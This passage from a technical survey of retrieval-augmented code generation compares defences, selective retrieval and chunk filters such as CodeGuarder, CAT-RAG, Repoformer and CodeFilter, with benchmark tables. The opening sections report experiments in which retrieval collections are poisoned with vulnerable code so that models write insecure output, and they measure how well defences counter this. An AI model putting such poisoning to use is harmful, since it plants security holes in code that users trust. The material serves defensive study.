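The experiment used four models and CyberSecEval, a benchmark that scans code for insecure patterns. The poisoned collection contained five matching vulnerable examples for each task. The table gives the average share of output in which the scanner found no insecure patterns.

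| Collection | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Poisoned | 50.6% | 66.5% |

CodeGuarder more than made up for the poisoning, but even with this defence, output was 6.6 points less secure when the collection was poisoned than when it was clean. On the short exercises in MBPP and HumanEval, all four models solved slightly more problems on the first attempt when given CodeGuarder's security advice.

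CodeGuarder did less well against the examples in *CodePoisonRAG*. The table gives the number of outputs, out of 85, that contained the chosen weakness.

| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 |

Even with the defence, Code Llama's 60 is far above the 25 it produced with clean examples. The defence also raised the average number of tokens per request from 1,238 to 2,236 and the average time from 5.2 seconds to 9.2, about 80% each.

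Abazar and colleagues tried to give similar advice in fewer tokens. Their system, CAT-RAG, groups the advice into about ten topics per programming language, such as file handling, and a small language model picks the topics that suit the request. In their comparison on CyberSecEval, CAT-RAG used 1,839 tokens per request and CodeGuarder used 3,155. CAT-RAG raised the share of secure output by an average of 23.6% in relative terms, compared with 12.1% for CodeGuarder. CodeGuarder's own paper reported a 20.1% gain, though with a partly different set of models and a different baseline.

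The advice can lower accuracy. On the 103 tasks with checks for both correctness and security, CAT-RAG reduced the number that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved correctly from 101 to 97, and the number it solved both correctly and securely from 64 to 61. Both numbers rose for the other two models.

With a poisoned collection, CAT-RAG made output more secure for all twelve combinations of model and programming language. But Abazar and colleagues also report results without retrieval, and when the vulnerable examples matched the tasks, eight of the twelve combinations were less secure with retrieval and CAT-RAG than with neither. The difference was a single task for one of the eight, but more than ten points for several. If a collection is this badly compromised, turning retrieval off is often safer than adding advice, though it also gives up the useful examples.

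Neither defence removes the vulnerable code from the prompt. Geng and colleagues came closer to doing so by retraining two retrievers on pairs of good and bad code, including secure and insecure versions of the same function. The retrained retrievers ranked the better version higher 20–30% more often and were about as good as before at finding relevant code. Three small, older models wrote fewer vulnerabilities when they used the retrained retriever's results. Retrievers can therefore be trained specifically for security, but this requires security labels, which accuracy and likelihood do not provide.

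### Near-copies with a single error

Ordinary bugs can be as hard for a retriever to detect as security holes. Take two invented functions:

```python
# correct
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18

# one wrong comparison
def is_adult(age):
    return age > 18
```

Both functions match the request "check whether a person is at least 18" equally well, because they have the same name, purpose and words. Calling each one with 18 shows which is wrong.

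In *EXECRETRIEVAL*, Kapoor and Khan (2026) built a benchmark from pairs like this. For each of 939 Python tasks, GPT-5.4 wrote a correct function, a set of tests and, with one exception, four faulty copies. Each copy had one deliberate error, such as a wrong operator, swapped arguments or a missing check for an unusual input. Kapoor and Khan ran all the code and kept a task only if the correct function passed all its tests and every faulty copy failed at least one.

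They then searched the full collection of 4,694 functions with 23 embedding setups and BM25. The table shows how often two of the embedding models ranked the correct function first as the number of faulty copies in the collection grew. The last column gives the rate for a retriever that always finds the right group of near-copies and picks one at random.

| Faulty copies per task | Gemini Embedding 2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Random choice within the group |
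|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 67.8% | 61.3% | 50% |
| 2 | 50.7% | 40.9% | 33% |
| 3 | 40.2% | 29.0% | 25% |
| 4 | 33.1% | 21.4% | 20% |

Gemini Embedding 2 performed best and always ranked the correct function in its top ten. When it ranked a wrong function first, that function was one of the task's own faulty copies 99.4% of the time. With four faulty copies, Qwen3-Embedding-8B did little better than chance. Across all the embedding setups, a faulty copy scored at least as high as the correct function in 44.3% of comparisons, so the scores did little to distinguish working code from faulty code.

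The size of the error made no clear difference. In a smaller test with four of the embedding models, putting two to four errors in the same function did not make it noticeably easier to reject. An embedding mostly captures what code is about, and a wrong comparison changes what the code does without changing its topic. Raising the similarity threshold would not help, because the correct function and its faulty copies have nearly the same score.

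Running the code can separate them, but only if a suitable test exists. Code in a repository often depends on other files, so a ten-line chunk may not run on its own. The function with the 1,024-bit key would also pass tests of ordinary behaviour. A collection may therefore need both tests and a security scan, and scanners produce false alarms.

How much this matters in practice is unknown, because Kapoor and Khan placed the faulty copies in the collection themselves and nobody has measured how often real collections contain them. Kapoor and Khan suggest likely sources, including failed attempts saved by coding agents, copied functions that developers later changed in only one place, and search indexes that include old commits. Indexing old commits would also bring in stale code.

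ExecRetrieval also tests only the ranking, not the code a model writes from the results. Since the best retrievers nearly always return the correct function in the top ten, a model would often receive it alongside its faulty copies. In the stale-code experiment, models given both versions usually chose the right one, perhaps because the unfinished code contained a clue. There may be no such clue when the fault is a wrong comparison.

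## Tests of models that decide whether to retrieve

Selective retrieval tries to avoid the harm from bad context by deciding for each request whether to retrieve. It can also save time, since Wu and colleagues found that even a simple word-matching search in a moderately sized repository took as long as generating the completion with a three-billion-parameter model.

### Three ways to decide

A system can search first and use the results only if they closely match the query. This saves no time because the search has already run. A close match can also be harmful. In the invoice example, the old definition of `format_price` scored slightly higher than the current one.

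A system can instead have the model write a draft without retrieval and search only if the draft looks uncertain. Wu and colleagues tried two measures of uncertainty, the probability of the least likely token in the draft and the entropy estimated from 20 sampled drafts. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers.

When StarCoder completed single lines and function calls in RepoEval, both policies matched the scores from always retrieving while using retrieved text on only half of the tasks. The uncertainty measures worked less well as the missing code got longer, and they failed on function bodies. This is probably because a long draft nearly always contains some uncertain token, such as the name of a local variable, even when the code is right.

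Using only the open file to predict whether retrieval is needed avoids a trial search or a trial draft. The prediction has to account for whether the model can produce the right code without retrieval and whether the missing code depends on other files.

### How Repoformer learns to decide

Repoformer, the model that Wu and colleagues trained in 2024, makes this prediction itself. They produced its training labels automatically:

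1. They took 18,000 Python repositories and cut gaps in the files, each a few lines long or a whole function body.
2. For each gap, they retrieved three chunks from the rest of the repository. In half of the cases the query included the missing code, to imitate systems that search with a draft.
3. StarCoderBase-1B filled each gap twice, once with the chunks and once without.
4. They labelled the gap "retrieve" if the chunks raised the output's edit similarity to the original code, and "don't retrieve" otherwise.

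About 30% of the 240,000 short gaps and 35% of the 120,000 function bodies got the label "retrieve".

Wu and colleagues then trained StarCoderBase models of four sizes on these examples. Each example starts with the code before and after the gap and a marker for the end of the file. If the label is "retrieve", a special token that requests retrieval comes next, followed by the chunks and the missing code. Otherwise, the example omits the request token and the chunks.

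The training loss has one part for the decision and one for the code:

L = λ × [−log p(d | X)] + [−log p(Y | X, R)]

Here X is the code around the gap, d is the labelled decision, Y is the missing code, and R is the retrieved text, which is empty if the label is "don't retrieve". The weight λ was 1. If the model gives the request token a probability of 0.7, the decision part of the loss is 0.36 when the label is "retrieve" and 1.20 when it is "don't retrieve". Training reduces this loss by moving the probability towards the label.

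The retrieval decision needs its own part of the loss because it is a single token. When Wu and colleagues merged the two parts into one ordinary loss, the many code tokens outweighed the decision token, and the model triggered retrieval almost every time.

When the trained model completes code, it reads the open file and computes the probability of the request token in one pass. The system retrieves if that probability is above a threshold, which Wu and colleagues set at 0.15 for function bodies and 0.2 for shorter code. With these thresholds, the 1B model retrieved for about 61% of RepoEval's lines and function calls. When the request token had to be the most likely next token, the model retrieved for only 18–19%.

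### Accuracy, abstention and speed

The table compares Repoformer, using the threshold, with untrained models of the same size that always retrieve. The last row comes from CrossCodeLongEval and the others from RepoEval.

| Task and measure | Untrained 1B, always | Repoformer-1B, selective | Untrained 16B, always | Repoformer-16B, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lines, EM | 51.19% | 54.40% | 61.25% | 61.75% |
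| Function calls, EM | 43.94% | 46.10% | 51.12% | 51.88% |
| Function bodies, tests passed | 25.71% | 28.79% | 42.86% | 44.18% |
| Blocks of a few lines, EM | 37.22% | 41.92% | 47.90% | 49.18% |

Repoformer did better on every task, though the gains were smaller for the larger model.

Wu and colleagues also checked the cases in which Repoformer-1B chose not to retrieve. They counted the choice as right if retrieval would not have improved the output. It was right 78% of the time on RepoEval's function bodies and more than 80% of the time on the other tasks.

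These figures are less impressive than they seem because retrieval improves only a minority of outputs. In the earlier comparison on RepoEval's function calls, retrieval improved about 20% of outputs, so skipping it at random would have been right about 80% of the time.

For lines and function calls, the probability that the model assigned to the token requesting retrieval roughly matched how often retrieval improved edit similarity. For function bodies, which were scored by unit tests, the probability did not match how often retrieval helped. Wu and colleagues suspect that this mismatch comes from the training labels, which measure closeness to the original text rather than whether the code works.

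The time savings are clearer. Compared with having the same trained model retrieve every time, the threshold rule cut waiting time by 27–28% for the 1B model and 16–17% for the 3B model, and edit similarity rose slightly. The stricter rule cut waiting time by 61–69% for the 1B model and 43–46% for the 3B model, but edit similarity fell by about one point. With a slower embedding retriever, the stricter rule cut waiting time by 65–71%.

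These figures measure waiting time, not computation. In the tests, the system started a search and a completion without retrieval at the same time, then waited only for the result it needed, so a tool built this way would still run every search.

### Separating the decision from the training

Unlike the untrained models, Repoformer decides when to retrieve and has had extra training in filling gaps in Python code. Wu and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives average edit similarity for the 1B models on CrossCodeLongEval.

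| Model | Retrieval | Blocks of a few lines | Function bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Never | 60.09 | 47.49 |
| Untrained | Always | 63.73 | 50.50 |
| Repoformer | Never | 66.22 | 49.77 |
| Repoformer | Always | 69.95 | 53.56 |
| Repoformer | Selective (about 75% of tasks) | 69.97 | 53.71 |

When completing blocks of code, Repoformer with selective retrieval scored 6.24 points higher than the untrained model that always retrieved. Training accounts for 6.22 of those points, and deciding whether to retrieve accounts for the other 0.02. When completing function bodies, the gain was 3.21 points, of which training accounts for 3.06.

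Most of the training gain on blocks came from practice at filling gaps. Wu and colleagues trained another version only to fill gaps, with no retrieved text in its examples. It scored 68.85 on blocks with constant retrieval, so practice at filling gaps explains about five of the six points and practice with retrieved text explains about one.

Another version of the model, trained with retrieved text but without the part of the loss for deciding whether to retrieve, scored 70.45 on blocks and 53.90 on function bodies when it always retrieved. This was slightly better than Repoformer with selective retrieval. If only accuracy matters, the best of these options was to skip the decision and always retrieve.

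Repoformer's decisions were still much better than chance. Retrieval raised its block score by 3.73 points on average, so skipping a random quarter of the searches would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points. Repoformer skipped a quarter without lowering its score, so it could identify a group of tasks on which retrieval made no difference on average. Skipping retrieval on those tasks saves time, but to raise accuracy noticeably, Repoformer would have to identify the tasks on which retrieval does harm.

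### Deciding for an unchanged model

Wu and colleagues used Repoformer-1B only to decide whether to retrieve, while six other models, including ChatGPT, wrote the code. These models were frozen, which removes the effect of training the generator. On RepoEval's line and function-call tasks, edit similarity was 0.16 to 1.02 points higher than with constant retrieval in all twelve comparisons, and waiting time was 18–32% lower.

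The gains are small but consistent, even though the training labels came from a different model, usually a much smaller one. Whether a gap needs code from other files seems to depend on the gap itself as well as on what a particular model has learned.

Perfect decisions about when to use retrieved text would raise accuracy only modestly. Based on the counts of improved and worsened function bodies reported earlier, StarCoder would have solved at most 46.4% of the functions, instead of 42.9%, if it had used retrieved text only where it helped. CodeGen-Mono-16B would have solved at most 29.2% instead of 24.2%.

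### A larger gain on programming exercises

The decision mattered more in *SRACG* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Its system has a model write 100 solutions to a programming exercise, together with a set of tests, and runs every solution on every test. It groups the solutions that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of solutions in each group by the number of tests they pass, so 60 solutions that pass the same 80 tests give 4,800. The highest product is the confidence score.

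SRACG retrieves only for the lowest-scoring third of tasks. For each of these, it adds one solved example to the prompt, with a step-by-step explanation of how the example works. It chooses the example partly because its structure resembles the model's own drafts. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

| Method | GPT-3.5-Turbo | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 59.82% | 82.80% |
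| Plain retrieval for every task | 56.21% | 80.22% |
| SRACG's retrieval for every task | 62.37% | 82.11% |
| SRACG's retrieval for the least certain third | 66.88% | 85.97% |

Neither model had any extra training, so the last two rows differ only in whether the model decided when to retrieve. Deciding added 4.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3.9 for DeepSeek-V3. If the tasks where the model was not uncertain, about two-thirds of the total, scored as they did without retrieval, the retrieved examples raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by about 21 points on the uncertain third and would have lowered it by about 7 on the rest. For DeepSeek-V3, the gain was about 10 points and the loss would have been about 6.

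Retrieval still caused some failures among the tasks that SRACG selected for it. Wang, Ma and colleagues counted a task as solved only if its pass@1 was 100%. With retrieval, GPT-3.5-Turbo newly solved 25 of the 54 selected tasks but failed 3 of the 21 it had solved without retrieval. Qwen-Turbo newly solved 17 but failed 2 of the 30 it had solved before.

The type of task may explain why deciding whether to retrieve helped more here than with Repoformer. These exercises are self-contained, so a model that can reliably solve one doesn't need retrieved context. In a repository, a model can be confident about a function it has never seen and still get its name or arguments wrong.

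SRACG would also be hard to use in a code editor. It needs 100 solutions before it decides whether to retrieve, and repository code is often difficult to run in isolation. The "least certain third" can only be identified within a batch of tasks, so a live tool would need a fixed cut-off. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared cut-offs on the same benchmarks they used for their reported results, so the chosen one may look slightly better than it would on new tasks.

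### Choosing between finished answers

A system can also have the model answer both with and without retrieval, then choose between the two answers. This requires a way to tell which answer is better.

*A Lightweight Framework for Adaptive Retrieval in Code Completion with Critique Model* (2024) describes CARD, which uses a machine-learning model to estimate how uncertain the code-writing model is. One function decides whether to retrieve, and the other returns the best of several candidate answers. Both add little overhead, and a tool can use either one alone.

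*Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* tested this kind of choice on short exercises. For each task, the open models wrote one answer without retrieval and one with each of five retrieval methods. The system discarded answers that were not valid Python or crashed when run, then chose the remaining answer whose embedding was closest to the task description's. The table gives average pass@1 for five open models and four commercial ones. The last row gives the score for a perfect choice among the same answers.

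| Method | Open, HumanEval | Open, MBPP | Commercial, HumanEval | Commercial, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 49.0% | 45.4% | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Best single retrieval method | 55.0% | 48.2% | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| System's choice | 59.8% | 60.6% | 86.7% | 77.6% |
| Perfect choice | 69.8% | 63.0% | 94.7% | 81.4% |

The open models gained 11 to 15 points over no retrieval, but the commercial models gained one point at most. For Claude Sonnet 4, the chosen answers were slightly worse than the answers written without retrieval on both benchmarks. The commercial models' answers often included a correct one, so the weakness was in choosing among them. Similarity to the task description is a poor test of correctness. In mathematics, optimisation and algorithms, the chosen answers did worse than those from a single retrieval method.

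The comparison also gives the system several attempts at each task and the baseline only one. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than from retrieval. A fairer baseline would let the model write the same number of answers without retrieval and choose among them.

In *CARET*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B write ten answers to each RepoEval code-completion task without retrieval, and a selector chose one. Exact matches rose from 27.62% to 32.25% on single lines and from 25.33% to 27.66% on function calls. Extra attempts can therefore improve accuracy even without retrieval.

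CARET's selector uses the code after the gap, which the model did not have when it wrote its answers. It scores each answer by how probable it makes this later code, with some weight given to how often the model wrote that answer. For example, if the next lines use `order1.id`, an answer that contains `order1.id` fits them better than one that has the number 1 instead.

In the full system, the model writes ten answers using one kind of retrieved context. If all ten differ, it writes ten more using another kind, and the system keeps the set whose answers agree more. Agreement is a good guide to correctness on short completions. The most common answer was right on 72–89% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, when at least nine of the ten answers matched, but on only 2–8% when no more than two matched.

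Across six models and three benchmarks, CARET's exact-match rate was on average 10.8 points higher than that of a single answer generated from a prompt with both kinds of context. This overstates the benefit, because that prompt was not always the best single-answer method. On RepoEval's single-line tasks, it scored lower than no retrieval for four of the six models. Compared with the best single-answer method for each model and benchmark, CARET's average gain was 6.3 points.

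Switching between contexts contributed little of this. When a majority vote chose the answer, switching raised DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's exact-match rate on single lines from 34.31% to 37.06% but barely changed its scores on the other two benchmarks. With the full selector, switching changed the six models' scores by −0.6 to +1.6 points.

The selector's advantage comes mainly from having the code after the gap. Without it, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's score on single lines fell from 41.75% to 34.94%. Putting that code directly into the prompt may work better. In Wu and colleagues' infilling tests, StarCoderBase-1B completed 43.44% of RepoEval's single lines exactly with no retrieval and only one attempt. The set-ups differ in other ways, but CARET's gains may be smaller for models that already receive the code on both sides of the gap.

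CARET used about 1.45 times the computation of a single answer and took 1.3 to 2.9 times as long. It doesn't suit function bodies, where all ten answers differed from one another on 96% of tasks and agreement gave no information.

### When good and bad chunks arrive together

Repoformer accepts or rejects all the retrieved chunks, so it cannot keep a useful chunk while dropping a harmful one. In the earlier example with two definitions of `format_price`, the correct code was most likely when the context included only the current definition, but Repoformer can only include both definitions or neither.

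Choosing between finished answers also doesn't help when both are wrong. For example, the model may call a function that does not exist when it has no retrieved text, and copy the old call when it has both the old and new definitions. Generating more answers may produce a correct one by luck, but the misleading definition is still in the prompt.

This limit may help explain why deciding whether to retrieve added so little accuracy for Repoformer. Many retrievals may contain both helpful and harmful text whose effects roughly cancel, so that retrieving and not retrieving score about the same. Keeping only part of the retrieved text can do better than either. In Li and colleagues' removal test, dropping only the negative chunks gave the most exact matches.

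*Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) describes OpenCoder, a system that estimates uncertainty separately for similar code, repository context and knowledge of APIs, and uses the estimates to filter the model's input. Such a system could drop similar code and keep the definitions of called functions, the combination that Gu and colleagues' results support. But the old and current definitions of `format_price` are the same kind of context, so keeping only the current one requires a decision about each chunk.

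## Tests of filters that judge each chunk separately

CodeFilter, which Li and colleagues built from their contribution scores, uses a language model to read the retrieved chunks one at a time and keep only those it predicts will help. The same model can then write the missing code or pass the chosen chunks to a different model.

### How CodeFilter learns and works

The training data came from 5,824 Python projects outside the benchmarks. To create each task, Li and colleagues removed a single line, a block of 2–20 lines or a function of fewer than 50 lines from a file. Half of the tasks included the code after the gap. For each gap, they retrieved ten chunks and labelled each one positive, neutral or negative by its contribution score. After discarding tasks where the file and the positive chunks held too little information, they had 43,610 tasks and more than 400,000 labelled chunks.

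The model learns five special tokens. Two are for decisions about the context as a whole ("more context" and "enough context"), and three are for labeling individual chunks. Some training examples contain chunks with their labels. Others contain only the positive chunks, followed by the missing code. The loss has the same two parts as Repoformer's, but the part for the decisions has a weight of 2 instead of 1.

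For the 20,076 tasks with no positive chunk, the model learned to output the "enough context" token immediately. The token therefore means that the retrieved chunks would add little, even if the file lacks something the programmer needs.

When the trained model completes code, it works through a loop:

1. It reads the open file and compares the probabilities of "more context" and "enough context". If "more context" gets at least 0.3 of the total for the two, the system retrieves ten chunks. Otherwise the model writes the code.
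2. It reads the highest-ranked chunk and predicts the label. If "positive" gets at least 0.3, the chunk stays in the prompt. Otherwise the system drops it.
3. After keeping a chunk, it compares "more context" and "enough context" again. It stops reading if the context is sufficient and otherwise goes on to the next chunk.
4. It writes the code from the open file and the chunks it kept.

The system is lenient in labeling chunks "positive." It checks that label first, so it keeps a chunk with a probability of 0.35 for "positive" even if the probability for "negative" is 0.60. It treats neutral and negative chunks the same way, so the distinction between them matters only in training.

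### The loop on the invoice example

Suppose the model asks for more context and reads the four candidates in order of their Jaccard scores. The probabilities here are invented.

| Chunk | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarly named helper | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Dropped |
| Old definition | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | Dropped |
| Current definition | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Kept, context now sufficient |
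| Unrelated file | – | – | – | Never read |

The model writes `format_price(total, order.currency)` from a prompt with one retrieved chunk instead of four.

The second row is uncertain because nothing in the open file shows that the old definition is out of date. If the model gave the old definition a probability of 0.45 for "positive", that definition would stay in the prompt. The model might then judge the context sufficient and stop before reading the current definition, which is one place further down. If it continued, it would probably keep both definitions. Each label it was trained on covers a single chunk, so the labels don't teach it to avoid this.

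Li and colleagues give a real case in which the loop worked. The task was to finish a test for `WildFunction`, a class in the mathematics library SymPy. CodeFilter labelled the first five chunks neutral, positive, negative, neutral and positive. It stopped after the fifth, which contained the class's definition and documentation. Its completion matched the original exactly, while the model that received all ten chunks got it wrong. Li and colleagues blame the negative chunk, which tests operations on number intervals. They may be right, but CodeFilter also left out seven other chunks, so the example doesn't show that this one caused the error.

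### Accuracy, prompt length and time

The main experiment used StarCoderBase-3B and 7B and CodeLlama-7B and 13B. It compared CodeFilter with three baselines: no retrieval, all ten retrieved chunks, and a version of Repoformer that Li and colleagues trained on their own data. The table shows average results across the four models. Function bodies are scored by unit tests and everything else by exact match.

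| Task | No retrieval | All ten chunks | Repoformer, retrained | CodeFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, infilling | 50.1% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.9% |
| Function calls, infilling | 40.3% | 47.9% | 49.1% | 51.3% |
| Blocks, infilling | 36.9% | 43.0% | 44.5% | 46.8% |
| Function bodies, infilling | 23.8% | 29.0% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Lines, left-to-right | 36.4% | 49.7% | 48.6% | 51.5% |
| Function calls, left-to-right | 28.4% | 40.3% | 39.2% | 41.8% |
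| Blocks, left-to-right | 26.7% | 38.2% | 37.8% | 39.1% |
| Function bodies, left-to-right | 19.8% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 26.8% |

Li and colleagues report that CodeFilter improves exact match by an average of 3% over using every chunk. The gain is 3.5 points in infilling and 1.4 points in left-to-right completion. They suggest that a model has to know what the missing code is for before it can judge a chunk, and the code before the gap often doesn't reveal this. On the 455 function-body tasks, CodeFilter solved 11 to 19 more in infilling and 3 to 13 more in left-to-right completion than the same model given every chunk.

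Huo and colleagues later ran CodeFilter as a baseline for their own system and found a similar pattern. On left-to-right function calls, CodeFilter scored 2.5 and 2.1 points higher than full retrieval with the two StarCoderBase models, but only 0.7 and 0.5 points higher with the two CodeLlama models.

The comparison with the retrained Repoformer is fairer than the one with untrained models, because both systems learned from the same projects. CodeFilter's exact-match rate was 2.4 points higher in infilling and 2.3 points higher in left-to-right completion. This result is the best evidence from the main experiment that judging chunks separately is better than accepting or rejecting all of them together.

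CodeFilter also helps when the search is better. With UniXcoder as the retriever, infilling of function calls scored 48.16% using the results of RepoCoder's second round of searching, and 50.72% after CodeFilter filtered those results.

The filters shorten prompts much more than they improve accuracy. Together, the ten retrieved chunks took up more than 1,500 tokens on every benchmark. Repoformer cut this by about 30% and CodeFilter by nearly 80%. On function calls, CodeFilter's prompts included an average of 355 retrieved tokens.

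Despite shorter prompts, generation with CodeFilter took 23–51% longer than with full retrieval, because the model still has to read a chunk before it can reject it. Retrieval took 22–41% less time, because CodeFilter skipped some searches. The total time depends on which step is the bottleneck. With a single process handling searches, CodeFilter cut the time for a function call from 3.4 seconds to 1.8. With eight processes, it saved only 0.2 seconds. In Huo and colleagues' tests with StarCoderBase-1B, CodeFilter took 947 milliseconds per request, compared with 661 for Repoformer.

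Stopping early also saves time, but it contributes little to accuracy. When Li and colleagues varied the threshold for "more context" between 0 and 0.3, exact matches on function calls stayed between 50.16% and 50.59%, a difference of about seven tasks. At a threshold of 0 the model never stops early, so deciding when to stop can account for almost none of the accuracy gain. Repoformer's results support the same conclusion.

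### Tasks with a negative chunk

If CodeFilter works by removing harmful text, it should help most when the retrieved chunks contain some. Li and colleagues therefore tested it on the function calls for which the retriever returned at least one negative chunk. The table adds CodeFilter's exact matches to the results reported earlier for these tasks.

| Model and setting | No retrieval | All ten chunks | CodeFilter |
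|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-7B, infilling | 11.02% | 10.63% | 22.83% |
| CodeLlama-7B, infilling | 10.24% | 9.84% | 20.47% |
| StarCoderBase-7B, left-to-right | 3.36% | 5.46% | 16.03% |
| CodeLlama-7B, left-to-right | 3.36% | 6.30% | 17.64% |

Accuracy at least doubled in every row with CodeFilter, and Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the filter removes noise. The results without retrieval make that hard to accept as the whole explanation. Turning off retrieval removes every negative chunk, yet StarCoderBase-7B still got only 11.02% of the infilling tasks right. The infilling percentages correspond to 28 correct answers without retrieval, 27 with all the retrieved text and 58 with CodeFilter, out of 254 tasks (the paper reports 285). Removing all the retrieved text therefore gained one task, and CodeFilter solved another 30.

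Left to right, where all ten chunks had beaten none, there was no net harm to undo, yet CodeFilter still gained about 11 points.

Two things could account for the extra tasks. One is that a task with a negative chunk may also have positive chunks whose benefit the negative chunk was cancelling. In the earlier removal test, the untrained StarCoderBase-3B's gain from dropping only the negative chunks works out to about 14 points on the tasks that had one. Positive chunks can therefore produce a gain as large as CodeFilter's once the negative ones are removed. But that test used labels computed from the correct answer, while CodeFilter has to predict them.

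The other possible cause is training. CodeFilter's generator had practised on 43,610 completion tasks, and the models it was compared with had not.

Over the whole benchmark, CodeLlama-7B solved 63 more function calls with CodeFilter than with all ten chunks. Of these, 27 came from tasks with a negative chunk and 36 from tasks without one. For StarCoderBase-7B, the figures were 31 and 16. Removing neutral chunks barely changed accuracy in the earlier test, so training is a likelier cause than filtering for the gains on tasks without a negative chunk.

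The choice of tasks also exaggerates the filter's benefit. This group contains only tasks in which a chunk lowered the probability of the correct answer, so the results with all ten chunks were bound to look poor.

### How much of the gain comes from training

CodeFilter based on StarCoderBase-3B completed 50.59% of RepoEval's function calls exactly. In the removal test, the untrained model reached 49.96% without the negative chunks and 49.47% with only the positive ones. The second result is the closer comparison because CodeFilter also keeps only positive chunks, and CodeFilter completed about 18 more tasks than the untrained model did in that setting.

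A filter that predicts the labels should not normally do better than one that uses the labels themselves. It could if the predictions were better than the labels, for example because CodeFilter's predictions take into account the chunks it has already kept and the labels do not. A simpler explanation is that training also made the model better at writing code. The scores with retrieval switched off support this, at 41.15% for the trained model and 39.09% for the untrained model.

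Training thus added about two points even with no chunks in the prompt. CodeFilter's full gain over using all ten chunks was 3.3 points, so filtering accounts for about 1.3 points if training adds as much with retrieved text as without it. Repoformer's results have the same confound, but selection's estimated share of the gain is much larger here.

### Filtering prompts for frozen generators

The cleaner test uses the same code-writing model with and without filtering. Li and colleagues had CodeFilter-3B choose the chunks and gave the filtered prompts to eight other models that had no extra training. The table gives exact matches on RepoEval's function calls, first with all ten chunks and then with only those CodeFilter-3B kept.

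| Generator | Infilling | Change | Left-to-right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15B | 50.66 → 51.72 | +1.06 | 42.46 → 42.90 | +0.44 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 40.90 → 42.21 | +1.31 | 37.34 → 38.84 | +1.50 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 47.59 → 49.22 | +1.63 | 40.90 → 41.65 | +0.75 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 48.66 → 49.47 | +0.81 | 42.28 → 43.46 | +1.18 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-16B | 49.78 → 51.59 | +1.81 | 42.03 → 42.96 | +0.93 |
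| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.84 → 45.97 | +4.13 | 42.56 → 42.63 | +0.07 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.21 → 36.27 | +2.06 | 31.14 → 32.02 | +0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.88 → 55.03 | +0.15 | 46.27 → 46.32 | +0.05 |

All sixteen scores rose, by an average of 1.6 points in infilling and 0.7 points in left-to-right generation, about half the trained systems' gains. The results are not independent, because every model received the same filtered prompts for the same tasks. Even so, a filter that removed useful chunks as often as harmful ones would have lowered some scores.

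Qwen2.5-Coder's gain of 4.13 points is not typical. With all ten chunks, it did worse in infilling than left to right, even though infilling gives the model more information and the seven other models all did better in infilling. It may have had trouble with long infilling prompts. If so, any method of shortening them might have helped. Without Qwen, the average gain in infilling is 1.3 points, the same as the rough estimate for StarCoderBase-3B after subtracting the effect of training.

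Two of the frozen generators also have trained versions, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model and setting | All chunks, frozen | Filtered, frozen | CodeFilter, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, infilling | 47.59% | 49.22% | 51.53% |
| CodeLlama-13B, infilling | 48.66% | 49.47% | 51.84% |
| CodeLlama-7B, left-to-right | 40.90% | 41.65% | 41.46% |
| CodeLlama-13B, left-to-right | 42.28% | 43.46% | 42.71% |

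In infilling, the filter accounts for 1.6 points of the 7B model's 3.9-point gain and 0.8 points of the 13B model's 3.2-point gain. The rest comes from training the generator, or from the larger models judging chunks better than the 3B model does. In left-to-right completion, the trained systems did slightly worse than frozen models using the 3B filter, so training CodeLlama brought no benefit beyond what the small filter could provide. Most of Repoformer's training gain came from training on infilling, and the same may be true of CodeLlama.

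Huo and colleagues compared prompts containing the chunks that CodeFilter kept with prompts containing only the chunks it dropped. The exact match rate was 49.31% with the kept chunks and 33.17% with the dropped ones, so CodeFilter can tell more useful chunks from less useful ones. The comparison did not include prompts without retrieved text, so it doesn't show whether the dropped chunks did harm or were merely useless.

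### Choosing chunks with the help of a draft

Most of CodeFilter's results depend on exact match, which penalises working code that differs from the original. *MRCoder* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested another filter with frozen generators and scored whole functions with unit tests.

MRCoder needs no labels. It retrieves whole functions and classes as chunks, ranks them, and divides the list into groups of four. A small model with 1.3 or 1.5 billion parameters writes a draft of the missing function from each group. The system keeps a chunk if it defines or uses an external function that the group's draft calls. It also keeps the chunk in each group that most resembles the draft. A model of about seven billion parameters writes the final code from the remaining chunks.

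The table gives the share of CoderEval's 230 Python tasks solved on the first attempt, by the number of chunks retrieved.

| Generator and method | None | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, all chunks | 24.4% | 31.7% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MRCoder | 24.4% | 37.8% | 40.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, all chunks | 25.2% | 31.3% | 30.0% | 28.3% | 23.9% |
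| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, MRCoder | 25.2% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 32.6% | 36.5% |

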